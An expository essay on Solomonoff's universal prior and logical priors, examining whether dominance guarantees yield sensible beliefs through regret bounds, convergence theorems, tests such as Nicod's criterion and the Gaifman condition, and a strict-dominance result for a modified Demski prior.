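# Do dominance guarantees for priors ensure sensible beliefs?

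## Priors, dominance and tests of sensible belief

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing any data. Bayes' rule determines how those probabilities should change as data come in, but it doesn't determine the prior itself. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed a single prior meant for every prediction problem. The main argument for it is that it has a property called dominance. Roughly, a prior dominates a rival if it gives every outcome at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives it. Solomonoff's prior dominates every rival that a computer could calculate, and some others. Some methods for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements have a similar guarantee.

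Suppose a reasoner whose prior has been proved dominant sees a sequence of a thousand 1s and no 0s. The definition of dominance doesn't directly settle whether the reasoner must now expect another 1, because it refers to neither the number 1,000 nor the next bit. Working out what dominance implies about either takes further argument.

### Predicting one bit at a time

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that one can recast any problem of inductive inference, such as predicting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven, as continuing a sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses the standard set-up, in which the sequence consists of bits. At each step the predictor looks at the finite string x of bits so far and gives a probability for each possible next bit.

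One function, a measure μ, is enough to produce all these predictions. It assigns to each finite string x the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probability of each string is divided between its two extensions, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). The conditional probability of a 1 after x is then μ(x1)/μ(x). The uniform measure treats the bits as tosses of a fair coin and gives every string of length n the probability 2^−n, so even after a thousand 1s it gives another 1 a probability of 1/2. Laplace's rule of succession comes from the measure for a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After n 1s in a row, it gives another 1 the probability (n+1)/(n+2), which is 1001/1002 after a thousand 1s. Both measures satisfy the probability axioms.

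Solomonoff proposed averaging over all such measures that a computer could calculate, rather than choosing one. The average is a mixture, P(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …, with positive weights that add up to at most 1. However, no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else, because no program can tell in general whether another program defines one. Around 1970 Leonid Levin avoided this problem by admitting a wider class that a program can list.

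In a semimeasure, the two one-bit extensions of a string x may have less total probability than x itself, so P(x0) + P(x1) ≤ P(x), and the empty string may have probability less than 1. The missing probability belongs to computations that print x and then never print another bit. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) obtain next-bit probabilities that sum to 1 by dividing P(x1) by P(x0) + P(x1) instead of P(x).

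A semimeasure P is lower semicomputable when some program, given x, prints estimates that never decrease and that converge to P(x) from below. The program gives no bound on how far the current estimate is from P(x), so someone watching the estimates can't tell when they are close enough to stop.

The machines behind all this read a stream of input bits and write a stream of output bits, and they cannot take back a bit once they have written it. A universal machine can run every other machine's programs. Its input starts with a codeword for some machine, and whatever follows the codeword is a program for that machine. Now feed a universal machine with tosses of a fair coin. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. As a sum over programs,

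M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where p ranges over the programs that make the machine print x, perhaps with more after it, leaving out any program that merely adds bits to a shorter one already in the sum. A 20-bit program contributes about a millionth and a 30-bit program about a billionth, so M favours strings that have short programs.

The same prior is also a weighted mixture. Every program for the universal machine consists of a codeword and a remainder, so the sum over programs can be grouped by codeword. The programs that start with machine i's codeword contribute 2^(−length of the codeword) times the probability that machine i, fed with coin tosses, prints x. Each machine corresponds to a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and each such semimeasure to some machine, so M is a mixture of all of them. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that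 summing over programs and mixing semimeasures yield exactly the same set of priors, except on the empty string. The set is large because there are infinitely many universal machines, different codewords give different weights, and each choice of machine gives a different Solomonoff prior.

### What dominance asks for

P dominates Q if some constant c above 0 gives

P(x) ≥ c · Q(x) for every finite string x.

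A prior P dominates Q if P(x) is at least a positive constant times Q(x) for every x, where the constant may depend on Q but not on x. A universal prior is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Any mixture dominates its components, and Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, takes the constant from the weights, since dropping every term of the sum except Q's leaves Q's weight times Q(x). Solomonoff's priors are therefore universal, but Wood and colleagues also construct a universal prior that no choice of machine produces. Sterkenburg argues that dominance, not the preference for short programs, is the property that provably makes these priors reliable.

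Dominance can be checked by hand for a mixture that gives weight 0.01 to "every bit is 1" and weight 0.99 to a fair coin. The string of ten 1s gets probability 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/1024, or about 0.01097. That is more than 0.01 times its probability under the first hypothesis and more than 0.99 times its probability under the coin. A ten-bit string containing a 0 gets exactly 0.99 times the coin's probability, which meets both bounds because the first hypothesis gives the string probability 0. The same check works at every length. After ten 1s, the mixture gives another 1 a probability of about 0.956, and after a thousand 1s, that probability is about 5 parts in 10^300 below 1.

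If the weight of "every bit is 1" is cut to 2^−2000 and the coin gets the rest, the mixture still dominates both hypotheses, because the definition only requires weights above 0. After a thousand 1s, the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 is still one half, to hundreds of decimal places. It rises noticeably only near the two-thousandth 1, where it reaches three quarters. In this toy case, at least, proving dominance doesn't settle what the reasoner expects after a thousand 1s, which depends on the size of the constant. Dominance does limit how much P's total loss can exceed Q's on any string, by an amount fixed by c.

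Dominance in this sense differs from two other uses of the term. In decision theory, one option statewise dominates another if it does at least as well however the world turns out. In epistemology, one set of beliefs accuracy-dominates another if it is closer to the truth in every possible world.

### Probabilities for sentences

A logical prior assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, including sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Demski adopted four rules for such a prior in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012). A refutable sentence gets probability 0, a provable sentence gets 1, no sentence gets a higher probability than a sentence it implies, and P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

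These rules apply ordinary probability theory to logic, and they allow no uncertainty about anything provable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so its probability must be at least that of "1 + 1 = 2", which is 1. If it is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the claim gets probability 0. But a person who has not computed the digit would reasonably give the claim a probability of one in ten.

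One response keeps the rules and gives intermediate probabilities only to sentences that the axioms leave open. Demski does this with a random theory, built by endlessly drawing random sentences, short ones more often, and discarding any that contradicts those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. A computer can only approximate this, since a contradiction may take arbitrarily long to find, and the approximations treat a sentence whose proof has not yet been found like any other uncertain sentence. Another response requires beliefs to obey the rules only in the limit, as logical inductors do. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices for sentences from which no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk.

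Reusing Solomonoff's prior M, with bit n standing for the truth of the nth sentence, would be simpler but has two problems. Nothing in M reflects the fact that the bits represent sentences, so, as Demski objects, after accepting A it would still give some probability to the negations of A's consequences. *Logical Induction* (2016) identifies a deeper problem. If a universal semimeasure gave positive probability to the complete consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), one could sample such an extension, which is impossible. So as the axioms arrive one by one, their joint probability falls towards zero, and the conditional probabilities may not be well behaved.

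Dominance still makes sense for a logical prior if there are strings to compare. Garrabrant and colleagues get these strings by setting aside an infinite list of symbols that do not appear in the axioms. The probability of the string 01 is then the probability of the sentence "the first symbol is false and the second is true".

### Five tests of sensible belief

The first intuition, from the example of the thousand 1s, is that a reasoner should expect a long unbroken regularity to continue. Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the chance that it would fail to rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. That is sensible for tomorrow, but his rule is less sensible over the long run. After n sunrises, it gives k more a probability of (n+1)/(n+k+1), which goes to 0 as k grows, so he should have been certain that the sun would some day fail to rise.

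Solomonoff's prior eventually does better here. The value M assigns to a run of 1s can only fall as the run gets longer, and dominance over "every bit is 1" keeps it above a positive constant, so it must settle at a positive limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov conclude that the probability of the run continuing for ever tends to 1, though the argument doesn't bound how long this takes. They also found an odd exception when the reasoner receives one extra, unexplained bit each day along with the news of the sunrise. For some streams of extra bits, the probability that the sun fails to rise the next day still shrinks to zero, but so slowly that a failure on some day has probability 1. No program can generate such a stream, and any computable random process would produce one with probability 0, so it is hard to say how much this exception matters.

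This test depends partly on what counts as a "regularity". A thousand 1s fit "always 1" and "1 up to the thousandth bit, then 0" equally well, but intuition plainly favours "always 1". This is Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue", which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists among the problems a theory of induction must face.

Another test is Nicod's criterion, which holds that an instance of a generalisation is evidence for it. For example, seeing a black raven is evidence that all ravens are black. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that Solomonoff's prior breaks this rule at some time steps.

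Mathematical beliefs should meet a statistical version of the same demand, and Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example of a prior that fails it. Suppose there are 10^100 sentences φ(0), φ(1) and so on, with no logical connection between them, and the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of them are true. It should then give each sentence a probability of about 0.9. Demski's random theory instead tosses a fair coin for each sentence it meets until it has used up the permitted falsehoods, after about 2 × 10^99 sentences, and then has to make all the rest true. Sentences with short names tend to come up early, so the probability of φ(0) stays near 0.5, as does that of φ(c) for any enormous number c with a short description.

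The third demand is that a reasoner grow confident of a true generalisation, since a probability can rise with every instance and still level off well short of 1. Hutter shows that Laplace's uniform prior over the fraction of ravens that are black fails this demand because it gives the single value "100%" a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Assuming a finite population hardly helps, because after n black ravens from a population of N, the probability that all N are black is (n+1)/(N+1). A thousand black ravens from a population of a million leave it at about 0.1%. Hutter's repair puts half of the prior on "100%" and spreads the other half uniformly. After n black ravens, the generalisation then has probability (n+1)/(n+2), or 99.9% after a thousand. The chance that the next raven is some other colour is then about one in a million, compared with 1 in 1,002 under Laplace's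 prior.

For logical priors, the relevant requirement is the Gaifman condition, under which the probability of "everything is F" must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n things are all F. Suppose "everything is F" has probability 0.1, but the probability that the first n things are all F never falls below 0.2. Then the reasoner's confidence in the generalisation never exceeds 0.1/0.2, or one half, however many instances it checks. If the prior meets the Gaifman condition and gives the generalisation a nonzero probability, that confidence approaches 1 as the reasoner finds more instances that are F. Demski concedes that the random-theory prior does not meet the condition.

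The fourth demand is to avoid near-certainty without evidence. Under J. B. S. Haldane's prior for coins of unknown bias, a single 1 makes it certain that the next toss will also be 1, which Hutter reasonably calls unacceptable. For sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues want no extreme belief that lacks a basis in proof. Hahn asks that every sentence of length ℓ that logic does not rule out get a probability of at least 2^−ℓ.

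This is in tension with the demand about true generalisations. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) show that no prior can both meet the Gaifman condition and give every satisfiable sentence a positive probability. If every instance of a generalisation is provable but the generalisation itself is not, the Gaifman condition forces the generalisation's probability to 1 and its denial's to 0, even though the denial is consistent. The condition is compatible with a weaker ban on zero probabilities.

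The demands so far concern a reasoner that only observes. The fifth concerns agents, whose actions affect what they observe, and requires that their beliefs let them discover their mistakes. The standard example involves AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which chooses actions by expected reward under a universal prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes a "dogmatic" universal prior under which the agent is nearly sure that departing from some arbitrary policy would bring zero reward forever. Unless the agent expects very little reward from the policy itself, it never departs from it and never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites this as a case where a badly chosen universal prior keeps AIXI from ever converging on optimal behaviour.

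It is disputed whether each of these five demands is a requirement of rationality. Leike and Hutter blame Nicod's criterion for the conflict and keep Solomonoff induction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) supports this choice with I. J. Good's 1967 example, in which seeing a black raven is strong evidence that the world contains a white one. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) goes further and argues that for every rule of induction, there is background knowledge that would refute it.

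## The case for dominance in sequence prediction

Advocates of Solomonoff's prior make large claims for it. In their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write that it "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. Sterkenburg quotes this line and then disputes it. Rathmanner and Hutter think that Solomonoff solved the problem of inductive reasoning in much the same sense that classical logic solves the problem of deductive reasoning. The main theorems behind these claims rest on dominance.

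### From dominance to a limit on total loss

Log loss charges a predictor −log₂ p bits when it gave probability p to the bit that actually came. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs one bit and 1/1024 costs ten bits. Let L(P, x) be the total loss of a prior P on the string x = x₁x₂…xₙ. Each conditional probability is a ratio, such as P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₁x₂)/P(x₁), so the intermediate terms cancel. For a prior that gives the empty string probability 1, as Solomonoff's does,

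L(P, x) = −log₂ P(x₁) − log₂ P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) = −log₂ P(x).

The total depends only on the probability that P gave to the whole string at the start. The same is true of a rival Q, so P's regret against Q is

L(P, x) − L(Q, x) = log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)).

If P dominates Q with constant c, then P(x) ≥ c · Q(x). That makes Q(x)/P(x) at most 1/c, and therefore

L(P, x) − L(Q, x) ≤ log₂ (1/c).

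Because neither x nor n appears on the right-hand side, the bound holds on every sequence and at every length, even if an adversary who knows P chooses the bits. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same fact in terms of evidence: no amount of data can favor a hypothesis in the class over the predictor by more than a bounded amount. Conversely, if P's regret against Q never exceeds b bits, then P(x) ≥ 2^−b · Q(x) for every x, so bounded log-loss regret against Q and dominance over Q are the same property.

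For Solomonoff's prior, c comes from the codeword that makes the universal machine run the rival. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that the regret is at most the length of the shortest such codeword, and that a poor choice of machine can make this length arbitrarily large.

A run of 1s shows how much the constant matters. "Every bit is 1" has zero loss on this sequence, so each figure below, in bits, is both a predictor's total loss and its regret against "every bit is 1".

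| Predictor | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Laplace's rule | 3.5 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Mixture of "every bit is 1" (weight 0.01) and a fair coin | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Mixture of "every bit is 1" (weight 2^−2000) and a fair coin | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The mixtures' losses level off at log₂(1/weight), as the bound requires. The fair coin and Laplace's rule don't dominate "every bit is 1", and their losses grow without limit. But Laplace's loss grows so slowly that after a million steps it is a hundredth of the loss of the mixture with the tiny weight. So a predictor that dominates with a huge constant can do worse for a long time than one that doesn't dominate.

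### Counting the bad predictions

The bound is easiest to interpret when some program prints the whole sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of every 74th binary digit of π, a pattern that a human would struggle to spot. A rival with the program built in gives each actual bit probability 1 and loses nothing, so all of P's loss is regret. P loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less. If c is 2^−200, P can lose at most 200 bits in total, so this can happen at most 200 times in the infinite sequence.

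A stricter standard for what counts as a good prediction allows more failures. If the actual bit gets a probability of 0.9 or less, the step uses at least 0.152 bits, so the same budget allows up to 1,315 of these steps. With a threshold of 0.99, it allows up to 13,793. Severe errors are rarer. A probability of 1/1024 or less uses at least ten bits, so it can happen at most 20 times.

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, add up the shortfalls 1 − p, where p is M's probability for each actual bit. Each shortfall is at most −ln p, so the sum over the whole infinite sequence is at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the measure that gives the sequence probability 1. For a 200-bit program, the bound is about 139. Because the sum is finite, the shortfalls must tend to 0, so M's probability for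 the actual bit tends to 1.

The 200-bit bound limits how many bad predictions P makes, but not when it makes them. P could incur all 200 bits of loss in the first 200 steps, or it could predict almost perfectly for a million steps and then give the next bit a probability of 2^−199. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that bounds on the total give no information about any particular prediction.

After a run of n 1s, M gives a 0 a probability of about 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. M therefore gives a 0 a slightly higher probability after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, because a million is easier to describe. This seems odd, since we intuitively expect confidence in a regularity to grow steadily. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the bound on total error keeps these peaks few and small, and that a reasoner who has lost count of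 its observations would average them away. Their reply is fair for long runs but doesn't help much with short ones, where the unspecified constant factor can matter more than K(n).

### Data from a computable measure

Most data are not the output of a fixed program, and for a biased coin even the best predictor goes on losing bits for ever. Solomonoff's convergence theorem covers this case. Suppose that a computable measure μ generates the sequence. As Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, states the theorem,

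Σₜ E[(M(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1).

The expression in square brackets is the squared difference between M's probability that the next bit is 0 and the true probability. E averages it over the sequences that μ might generate, and the sum runs over all time steps. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on μ.

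The proof relies mainly on dominance. Because M dominates μ, its regret against μ is at most about K(μ) bits on every sequence, and therefore on average. The average regret at each step is the relative entropy between the two predictions, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In natural-log units, this is at least twice the squared difference between the predictions, so the squared differences add up to at most about half of K(μ) ln 2 on average.

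If μ has a 200-bit program, the bound is about 69, ignoring the constant. An error of at least 0.1 in the predicted probability adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of steps with an error that large is at most about 6,900. As with deterministic sequences, the theorem doesn't determine when these errors occur. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (Hutter, 1999) calls the theorem the key result justifying Solomonoff's method for long sequences of low complexity, and the justification depends on both conditions. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2008) also gives convergence theorems for unordered collections of data and for pairs in which the task is to predict the second member from the first.

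Because the sum is finite, M's predictions converge to μ's with μ-probability 1. Sequences on which they fail to converge can still exist, but μ gives the set of them probability 0. If μ is a fair coin, for example, an endless run of 1s is a possible outcome with probability 0, and on that run M's probability for another 1 tends to 1 while μ's stays at one half. This isn't a defect in M. Hutter points out that a single prior can converge to so many different measures only because the sequences typical of one measure differ from those typical of another. He also shows that dominance alone doesn't determine whether M converges on every sequence that counts as random for μ.

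The convergence extends beyond the next bit to events about the entire infinite future. For any computable μ, the largest gap between M's and μ's probabilities for any event tends to 0 with μ-probability 1. Rathmanner and Hutter use this to argue that M comes to assign high probability to true generalisations. Suppose a reasoner observes a stream of objects, some of them ravens, and the computable process that selects them never produces a non-black raven. Then M's probability that no non-black raven will ever appear tends to 1. The objects need not be independent draws from a fixed population, which is a considerable advantage over Laplace's approach. This result is compatible with M's violations of Nicod's criterion, since a probability can fall at some steps and still tend to 1.

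*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* relies on the same kind of convergence for agents in a world that keeps changing because other agents in it are learning. Convergence doesn't require the future to resemble the past, as long as the true process is in the class the agent's prior covers.

### Reliability and optimality

Sterkenburg distinguishes two defences of Solomonoff's prior, reliability and optimality. The convergence theorem supports reliability, which means that the predictor converges to the right probabilities if the world is computable. The regret bound supports optimality, which means that the predictor loses little more than any rival in a given class, whatever the world is like.

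Reliability is the more attractive of these, since it concerns the truth of the predictions. But it rests on the assumption that the world is computable, which is hard to test. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a very weak assumption, and it covers nearly every model that scientists use. Sterkenburg still counts it as an inductive assumption, and cites the statistician Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, isn't subject to the computational limits that bind statisticians.

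The optimality defence assumes that the competing prediction methods are computable, rather than that the world is. Any method people could follow is plausibly computable, so a prior that dominates every computable measure has bounded regret against every such method. If the data come from an uncomputable source, M may fail, but no computable method will do much better. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. No computable measure has exactly this bias, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply directly. But Laplace's rule is computable and learns any bias, and M's expected loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most about the length of a short program, so M learns the bias too.

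The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a similar argument. As Briesen explains in *In Defence of Science*, Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show induction to be reliable, and tried to show instead that it is guaranteed to do no worse than any alternative and may do better. His argument was about estimating long-run frequencies. If the frequency of an outcome approaches a limit, then projecting the frequency observed so far will eventually find that limit. Sterkenburg considers Reichenbach's proposal ultimately unconvincing and the version based on regret more promising.

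Gerhard Schurz's meta-induction applies induction to prediction methods instead of to events. *Meta-Induction* (Schurz 2020) concedes that no method can be optimal among all possible methods, because for any method one can imagine a world designed to defeat it and another method that predicts that world perfectly. But a meta-inductivist with access to the successful method can imitate it. Schurz therefore claims optimality only among accessible methods, and argues that inaccessible ones are irrelevant to what anyone should believe.

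A Bayesian mixture imitates in this way. Its prediction is a weighted average of its components' predictions. After each bit, it multiplies each component's weight by the probability that the component gave to that bit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the mixture that starts with a weight of 0.01 on "every bit is 1" and 0.99 on a fair coin, ten 1s raise the weight on "every bit is 1" to about 0.91, so the mixture then mostly follows the more successful component.

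Schurz holds that the optimality of meta-induction justifies ordinary induction about the sun or ravens only with the further premise that inductive methods have predicted better than others so far. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2019), Sterkenburg concludes that the argument comes "remarkably close" to an actual justification of induction, with qualifications, including one about this record of success.

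Sterkenburg points out that a mixture that is optimal in this sense can fail to converge to the correct bits of a sequence even when some rival does. The bound compares only total losses, and a rival's losses can shrink to zero so slowly that they still add up to infinity. A mixture that does better on most steps can therefore make a terrible prediction now and then and still satisfy the bound.

The guarantee also depends on how predictions are scored, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) acknowledge in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose each predictor must guess the next bit and is scored by its number of mistakes. For any strategy, there is a sequence on which every guess is wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. The earlier limit of 200 bad predictions still holds, because it applies only when a rival in the class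 predicts the whole sequence with certainty. A sequence on which M guesses wrong at every step is uncomputable, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that it would arise naturally.

Even so, they prefer the optimality defence. They argue that what a reasoner knows limits which rival predictors anyone could build, even though it can't limit how complicated the world is. Their main theorem replaces the length of the rival's program with a smaller quantity, the amount of information the program contains about the data. They measure this information by how many bits of loss the universal predictor would save if it were given the rival's program. For instance, if a rival's program contains an infinite list of random bits unrelated to the data, the usual bound is useless because the program is infinitely long, but the new bound is small. A rival can beat the universal predictor by a wide margin only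 if its program already contains a lot of information about the data, and no short program can generate that information by itself.

It is hard to see how a reasoner could reject the argument for dominance on its own terms, but the argument only supports a claim about competitive performance. A prior could satisfy the dominance guarantee and still produce strange beliefs until its extra prediction loss reaches the limit the guarantee allows.

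### The choice of universal machine

Each universal machine gives a different Solomonoff prior, so defenders need to explain why the choice doesn't make the predictions arbitrary. Part of their answer is that any two universal priors dominate each other, because each belongs to the class that the other dominates. Their total losses on any sequence therefore differ by at most a fixed number of bits. If a computable measure generates the data, both priors converge to it with probability 1, and so to each other. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, where a suitable machine can make the prior predict any continuation.

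Sterkenburg objects that agreement up to a constant is less reassuring than it seems. For two fixed machines, the constant becomes small relative to the length of the data as the data grows, but if we choose the machines after fixing the data, the ratio between the two probabilities can be anything. On some sequences, two given universal priors also never converge to the same predictions, although a computable source would produce these sequences with probability 0.

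Rathmanner and Hutter also reply that no real reasoner starts from nothing. They describe two ways to give M background knowledge y before it predicts x. One is to supply y to the universal machine as an extra input, which shortens the programs for hypotheses that are easy to state given y. The other is to put y before the data and have M predict the continuation of the combined string yx. At the extreme, y could be all of scientific knowledge. The combined string would then be very long even when x is short, and they expect the choice of machine to have little effect.

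A bound on future errors lends some support to this. After n observations, M's expected total error from then on is at most (K(μ | x₁…xₙ) + K(n)) ln 2, plus a constant, where K(μ | x₁…xₙ) is the length of the shortest program for μ given the data so far. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one image, which takes about a million bits to describe. Before any data arrive, the bound is on the order of a million errors. After the image has appeared once, a very short program can copy it, and the bound on all further errors drops to a small number.

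The added constant still depends on the machine, and even after a long history, M may not have made all the bad predictions that the bound allows. If an odd machine's errors concern situations that never came up in y, placing y before the data doesn't remove them. Doing so makes such errors less likely in practice if nobody chose the machine to cause them, but it doesn't guarantee that they will end by any particular time.

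Ebtekar and colleagues extend the extra-input method by giving the universal machine access to everything the reasoner already knows, including any programming languages it can use. If a more suitable machine is available, its description is already part of that knowledge, so M needs only a short pointer to use it. They acknowledge that when the knowledge is finite, this amounts to ordinary Solomonoff induction on another universal machine with the knowledge built in. Their answer is therefore more a recommendation about which machine to use than a proof that the choice doesn't matter.

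Rathmanner and Hutter considered their two methods nearly equivalent in theory, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that the two can give different predictions even when the background knowledge is as simple as a long run of 0s. If M treats the run as earlier data, its probability that the next bit is a 1 tends to 0 as the run gets longer. If M receives the run as an extra input and starts predicting afresh, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, however long the run. This is because M must then dominate predictors on the new data alone, including one that predicts a 1.

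## The case for dominance in beliefs about mathematics

Someone who predicts bits learns one step later whether the prediction was good, but a mathematical conjecture may stay open for centuries, and if the axioms don't settle it, the answer never comes. Nevertheless, logical induction and a modified version of Demski's random theory both assign probabilities to sentences in a way that dominates Solomonoff's prior.

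### Random theories and random programs

Demski's original process discards any sentence that contradicts those already in the theory, which is enough to make its probabilities consistent with logic. A provable sentence can't contradict a consistent theory, so the process never rejects it and eventually draws it, which gives it probability 1. If A implies B and the theory already contains A, the process can no longer add anything that contradicts B, so it will eventually add B. B is therefore at least as probable as A.

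As a predictor of bits, the original process probably has a weaker guarantee than dominance, because sentences of logic may be a wasteful way to write down programs. Demski compared the process, P, with a mixture, Q, of programs that may print the bits of a sequence in any order. He thought P could probably match Q only in the sense of exponential dominance, P(x) > α · Q(x)^β for some positive α and β. P's total loss, measured in bits, is then at most β times Q's loss plus a constant. If β = 2, P could lose two million bits on data on which Q loses one million, whereas ordinary dominance would keep the gap below a fixed number of bits however long the data.

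Benja Fallenstein, Demski and a colleague developed a later version that draws programs instead of sentences. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes the procedure. A universal machine reads an endless series of coin tosses as a program and prints a finite or infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, the procedure adds all of it to the theory, and otherwise it adds none of it. This step repeats forever, with fresh tosses each time. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it eventually enters the theory.

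Because a list is added as a whole, one short program can contribute infinitely many sentences. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, since induction is a separate axiom for each property the language can express, but a short program can list them all. If that program is 500 bits long, it is drawn first with probability 2^−500, so the prior gives the whole of Peano arithmetic at least that probability.

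No computer can carry out this procedure exactly, because checking an infinite list for consistency requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. A computer can approximate the procedure in stages. At stage t, it runs a sample of programs for a limited time, then searches each list for contradictions for a number of steps equal to a tower of t 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). At stage 5, that number has 19,729 digits. The approximate probabilities converge to the exact ones, but nobody could run more than the first few stages.

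### Two theorems about the modified prior

To apply this prior to data, *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* adds one predicate, here called B, to the language of Peano arithmetic. B(n) means that the nth bit of the data is 1. The axioms of arithmetic don't mention B. Let P(x) be the probability of the sentence that describes the string x.

The first theorem is that P dominates Solomonoff's prior M. Consider a program that simulates the universal machine behind M, feeds it the remaining coin tosses, and asserts B(n) or its negation for each bit the machine prints. These assertions can't contradict arithmetic, so if the process draws this program first, it accepts the list, and the data bits then have the probabilities that M gives them. If the program is c bits long, the process draws it first with probability 2^−c, so P(x) ≥ 2^−c · M(x) for every string x. P loses at most c bits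 more than M, so its regret against every computable predictor is also bounded.

The second theorem is that the dominance is strict, meaning that M doesn't dominate P in return. Once all the sentences of arithmetic that don't contain B are numbered, a program can assert, for each such sentence S, that B holds of S's number exactly when S is true. This program is finite and its assertions are consistent with arithmetic, so it enters the theory with positive probability. When it does, the data bits must spell out a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, that is, a consistent assignment of true or false to every sentence. Each extension has probability 0, but the set of all of them has positive probability, just as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability 0 of being exactly 0.3 but is certain to lie in the interval.

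M gives this set probability 0. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program prints a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, and a result of Antonín Kučera implies that a program with access to coin tosses can't do so with positive probability either. *Logical Induction* contains an elementary argument for this, roughly as follows. Every such extension includes either the sentence "program n halts and prints 1" or its negation, and it includes the true one whenever program n halts and prints 0 or 1, because the result of any finished computation is provable in Peano arithmetic.

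Suppose M gave the extensions a total probability of 0.1. Some finite list of opening strings would then cover all the extensions and have a total M-probability of at most 0.12. To get a verdict on program n, a computer could refine its estimates of M on continuations of those strings until the estimates totaled 0.08, then adopt the verdict with the larger share, which is at least 0.04. If that verdict were wrong, at most 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08 would remain for the extensions, which have 0.1 by assumption. So this procedure would be right about every program that halts and prints 0 or 1. But a program could run the procedure on itself and print the opposite answer, which is a contradiction.

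The post defines dominance over all events, including sets of infinite sequences, whereas the usual definition covers only finite strings. Its author doubted that strictness would hold under the usual definition, since no single sequence has positive probability under P and probability 0 under M. A commenter then proved that the two definitions are equivalent for measures. Suppose M(x) ≥ c · P(x) for every string x. An event that depends on finitely many bits is a union of non-overlapping string events, so adding up the inequalities extends them to that event. Increasing unions and decreasing intersections of such events generate all the others, and both operations preserve the inequality. But P gives the set of extensions positive probability and M gives it 0, so the inequality cannot hold for every string.

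The commenter added that the proof covers measures, while M is only a semimeasure, but that gap is easy to close in this case. For every length k, the strings of length k that begin some extension have total probability at least some fixed ε under P, while their total under M shrinks to 0 as k grows. Some string x among them must therefore have a ratio P(x)/M(x) at least as large as the ratio of the totals, which grows without limit. So M's regret against P has no bound, even though P's regret against M never exceeds c bits.

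This result is surprising because M is already the largest prior of its kind. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) points out that M therefore gives positive probability to the broadest class of sets any such prior can. P can give positive probability to more sets only because no program can approximate it from below. The gain is irrelevant to ordinary forecasting, since no computable process, even a random one, has a positive chance of producing a sequence to which P gives positive probability and M gives zero. It matters more for beliefs about mathematics, because the truths of arithmetic form such a sequence.

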